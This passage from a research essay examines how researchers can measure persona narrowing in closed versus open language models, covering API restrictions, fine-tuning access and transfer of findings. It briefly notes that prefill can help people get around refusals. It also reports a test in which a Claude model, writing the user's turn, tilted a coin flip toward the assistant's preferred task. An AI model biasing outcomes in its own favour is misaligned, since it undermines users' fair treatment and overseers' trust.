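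At GPT-6 Sol's launch price of $10 per million output tokens, 100,000 replies of 300 tokens would cost $300, plus the cost of the model's reasoning and the judge. The judge's errors are a bigger obstacle than the price. If the judge mislabels one reply in a thousand as the joker's, it will flag about 100 replies, nearly all of them wrongly.

Endpoint access also shows how a model responds to requests for another character. Kumar and colleagues ran such a test on Olmo 3 7B Instruct, and it would work just as well on a closed model. They picked situations where the human adviser had challenged the person and sampled six replies to each. At least one reply challenged the person constructively in only 7.9% of these situations. When the prompt included a hint about the human adviser's approach, that rate roughly tripled, to between 21% and 24% on 77 matched situations. The model could therefore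 take this approach but seldom did so without the hint.

A prompt that brings out a character shows that the model has it. If forty prompts fail, the model may have lost the character, may be suppressing it, or might have responded to a different prompt. The recognition test that Dierking and colleagues used narrows down these explanations somewhat, but it can't decide between them, because on some questions their models recognised the matching answers and still didn't follow the request.

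Finally, an outsider can compare dated versions of a product while both are available. This shows how the product changed but not which training stage caused the change, since the newer version may have a new base model, new preference data or both.

Such comparisons are also possible only while the models remain available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the August 2025 version of GPT-5, sixteen months after its release, and the company normally gives at least six months' notice. Anyone who may want the comparison later should save a large sample of replies now. That sample will cover only the prompts used at the time, whereas a researcher with downloaded weights can run new prompts later.

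### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google allow

Over the past two years, outsiders have lost several of the tools that made closed models easier to study.

OpenAI used to sell access to base models. It scheduled the last two on its list, babbage-002 and davinci-002, to shut down on 28 September 2026, and suggested GPT-5.4 mini or GPT-5 mini, both post-trained models, as replacements. Neither old model was the base of a current ChatGPT model, so losing them matters less for measuring what post-training changed. They were useful mainly as examples of how a model writes before post-training.

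Token probabilities matter more, because an API that returns them lets a researcher see, without sampling thousands of replies, that the joker's opening word had a 0.1% chance. OpenAI does not offer them for GPT-6 Astra, which also accepts no custom temperature or top-p setting. Dierking and colleagues scored their multiple-choice questions from the probability of the first token, so their method would not work on this model unchanged. A researcher could instead ask each question 100 times and count the answers, but this would cost a hundred times as much and give a standard error of up to five percentage points per question.

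Google went in the same direction, though the evidence is less firm because it comes from users' reports. In 2025, Google announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that Gemini on its cloud platform, Vertex AI, would return the probabilities of each chosen token and its top alternatives. J_Kvt, a developer on Google's forum, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash no longer did so, although 2.5 Flash still did. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users said that the feature had worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 and then stopped with an error message. One said it had also stopped on 2.5, so the reports conflict about that version.

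Even when it works, this kind of access covers only the tokens the model chose and a few alternatives at each position, so a researcher can't use it to score a complete reply written in advance, which open weights would allow. Kou and colleagues' method for identifying what a training stage favours requires that score from the models before and after the stage.

Anthropic's main change is that Claude 4.6 and later models don't support prefill, according to Agno. With prefill, a request ends with a partial assistant message and the model continues directly from it, as Anthropic's API reference explains. In 2025 the company recommended this for keeping a character consistent in role-play, in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*. Prefill is the closest a chat endpoint comes to a base model's prompt, because the researcher can write the first line in the character's voice.

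Anthropic then restricted sampling, making Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k (a cap on how many tokens the sampler considers). LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many developers' models, lists the same restriction for Claude Fable 5.1, along with the ban on prefill. Anthropic's *Migration guides* show that it has since moved on to Fable 5.2 and a 5.5 series, where the same limits probably apply.

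These changes make some experiments impossible. Karouzos and colleagues tested whether Olmo 3 Think's long reasoning caused its lack of variety by prefilling an empty reasoning block, which made the model answer straight away. Variety didn't recover in any group of tests, while accuracy on some maths and code tests fell by about 30 points. They concluded that the narrowing was in the weights and not in the answer format. This test can't be run on a Claude model without prefill, and GPT-6 Astra has no setting that turns its reasoning off.

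Fixed sampling settings also make closed models harder to compare with the open checkpoints. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6. If a closed model accepts only its default temperature, the researcher has to resample the open models at that default, which is feasible as long as the developer publishes it and applies it in the ordinary way.

Developers may have good reasons for these limits. For example, prefill can help people get around refusals. But the limits also apply to anyone trying to measure a model's range of characters.

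### Between an endpoint and a full release

Some forms of access fall between a chat endpoint and a release like Olmo 3. The table compares what each can answer.

| Access | Default persona and response to requests | Total narrowing since the base model | Narrowing at each stage | Traces of a missing character inside the model | Data responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint only | Yes | No | No | No | No |
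| Endpoint with fine-tuning | Yes | No | Only for stages the customer adds | Indirect hints | Only for the customer's own data |
| Final weights only | Yes | No | No | Yes, within the limits of the tools | No |
| Base and final weights | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, in both versions | No |
| Weights and data for every stage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at every stage | Yes, by retraining |

Many open-weight families belong in the fourth row, and some only in the third. Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba has not released the base model for Qwen 3 32B. Anyone can download the finished model and read its activations, but nobody outside the company can measure how much range it lost in post-training.

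Where a base model is available, it may not be a clean starting point, because its training may already have included instruction data, as Olmo 3's midtraining did. Outsiders know about that data only because Ai2 published the recipe, and other developers may include instruction data without mentioning it.

Fine-tuning services let customers train a finished commercial model further. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* documentation describes checkpoints saved during the customer's run. These checkpoints form a sequence, but it starts where OpenAI's post-training ended.

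Fine-tuning might still give a hint about whether a character is suppressed or gone. If training on fifty examples of a pushy salesman also produces opinions and habits that weren't in the examples, the character was probably still in the model. The researcher would need a comparison, such as fifty examples of an invented character with an arbitrary set of habits that no pretraining text could contain. If the model learns to play the salesman far faster and fills in more of what the examples left out, it was drawing on something it already had, though that might be general knowledge about salesmen rather than a character that post-training suppressed.

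OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning of its models. Since May 2026, organisations that had never used it have been unable to start. Since July, the restriction has also applied to anyone who had not recently used a fine-tuned model, and from 6 January 2027 no existing customer will be able to create new jobs. A user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* said that only the GPT-4.1 models were open to supervised training and only o4-mini to reinforcement learning. OpenAI also scheduled o4-mini to shut down in October.

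A developer can use its private checkpoints to answer questions that no outsider can. Anthropic's coin-flip test, for example, compared the finished Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its unreleased base model. An outsider would struggle to repeat even the half that concerns the finished model, because the test has the model write the user's turn and Anthropic's public API generates only the assistant's next message. The test also compared only these two endpoints, so it doesn't show whether SFT, preference training or reinforcement learning introduced the bias.

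Developers could help answer this question without releasing weights. They would need to run the same set of persona prompts on the model saved after each training stage and report the results, along with the number of replies, the sampling settings, the judge, and how they chose which results to publish.

An outside evaluator working inside a company faces the same limit. If they receive only the version about to go on sale, perhaps with its filters switched off, they can separate filters from trained behaviour, which a customer can't do, but they can't tell which stage removed a character. That would require the checkpoints from between the stages, permission to prompt them as plain text, and preferably some access to the data. An agreement that promises "access to models before release" may include none of this, so anyone negotiating one should ask explicitly for the intermediate checkpoints.

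### Whether the open results carry over

One could still object that the open lineages are a poor substitute for closed models. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, and the leading commercial systems are presumably far larger. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3 32B, roughly matches it at maths, scoring 96.2% against 95.4% on MATH. It trails by 69.1 to 75.6 on AlpacaEval, which is closer to the subject of personas. Both models are a long way from the commercial frontier.

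The sceptic's better point is that some companies use character training, which deliberately shapes an assistant to fit a written description of its character, and Ai2 did very little of this. Its nearest equivalents are the 290 prompts about Olmo's identity and the filters on other developers' names. If a closed model's character comes mainly from a stage that the open recipes lack, studies of Olmo checkpoints will miss that stage.

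The evidence on transfer is mixed, and what carries over depends on the kind of claim.

The direction of the change seems to carry over well to closed models. In Olmo 3 7B, the share of "Healer" advice rose from 26.9% in the base model to 70.2% after SFT and 78.2% after DPO, and ended at 74.0%. The share is at least 91% in the three commercial models, so they favor the same persona but are more concentrated on it. Under the same judge, but on a somewhat different set of situations, the final Olmo model's effective number of personas was 2.33. The agreement is real, but it doesn't identify the cause, because character training, preference data that rewards warmth and SFT on replies from another reassuring model would all produce the same persona.

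Kou and colleagues also compared dialect matching in the base and final versions of 12 further open-weight families, including several from Qwen and DeepSeek. The final versions tended to match informal users less in all 12 families, and British spelling less in nine. The five deployed chatbots also barely matched informal writing (ratios of at most 0.053) or African American English (at most 0.009).

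However, the chatbots' ratios for Nigerian Pidgin ran from 0.116 to 0.502, while no post-trained open model scored above 0.046. The chatbots often answered a Pidgin speaker partly in Pidgin, which someone who had studied only Olmo and Tülu would not have predicted. Larger models may know Pidgin better, or the companies may have trained on more multilingual data and treated Pidgin as a separate language. Testing only the finished models cannot distinguish between these explanations.

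Researchers can test mechanisms directly in a closed model if they can fine-tune it. Dierking and colleagues applied the same one-sided SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and all three became harder to steer towards the opposing view. This is the most convincing evidence of transfer, because the researchers made a known change to the closed model themselves. It shows that a finished OpenAI model can lose steerability as an open one does, but not that OpenAI's own post-training had that effect.

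Findings about particular post-training stages transfer least well to closed models. If the stage where the loss occurs differs between Think and Instruct, two branches of one family, there is little reason to expect it to be the same in Claude or Gemini. In the study of one-line persona descriptions, one model's pattern of changes was also nearly useless for predicting another's.

I would therefore use the open lineages to learn what post-training can do to a model's range of characters and which measurements are likely to mislead, but not to claim that a method such as DPO narrowed a particular commercial model.

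Researchers could run an inexpensive test of the sceptic's argument about character training by repeating the coin-flip test on each Olmo 3 checkpoint. The open weights let them have the model continue the user's turn. They would count how often the coin lands on the side that gives the assistant the pleasant task, and swap the sides to cancel any general bias toward heads. If the finished Olmo models stay near 50%, then whatever made the assistant's preferences affect the user's turn in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is probably missing from Ai2's recipe or needs a larger model. If they drift away from 50%, the checkpoints would show at which stage the drift begins, and researchers could look for the cause in the published data.
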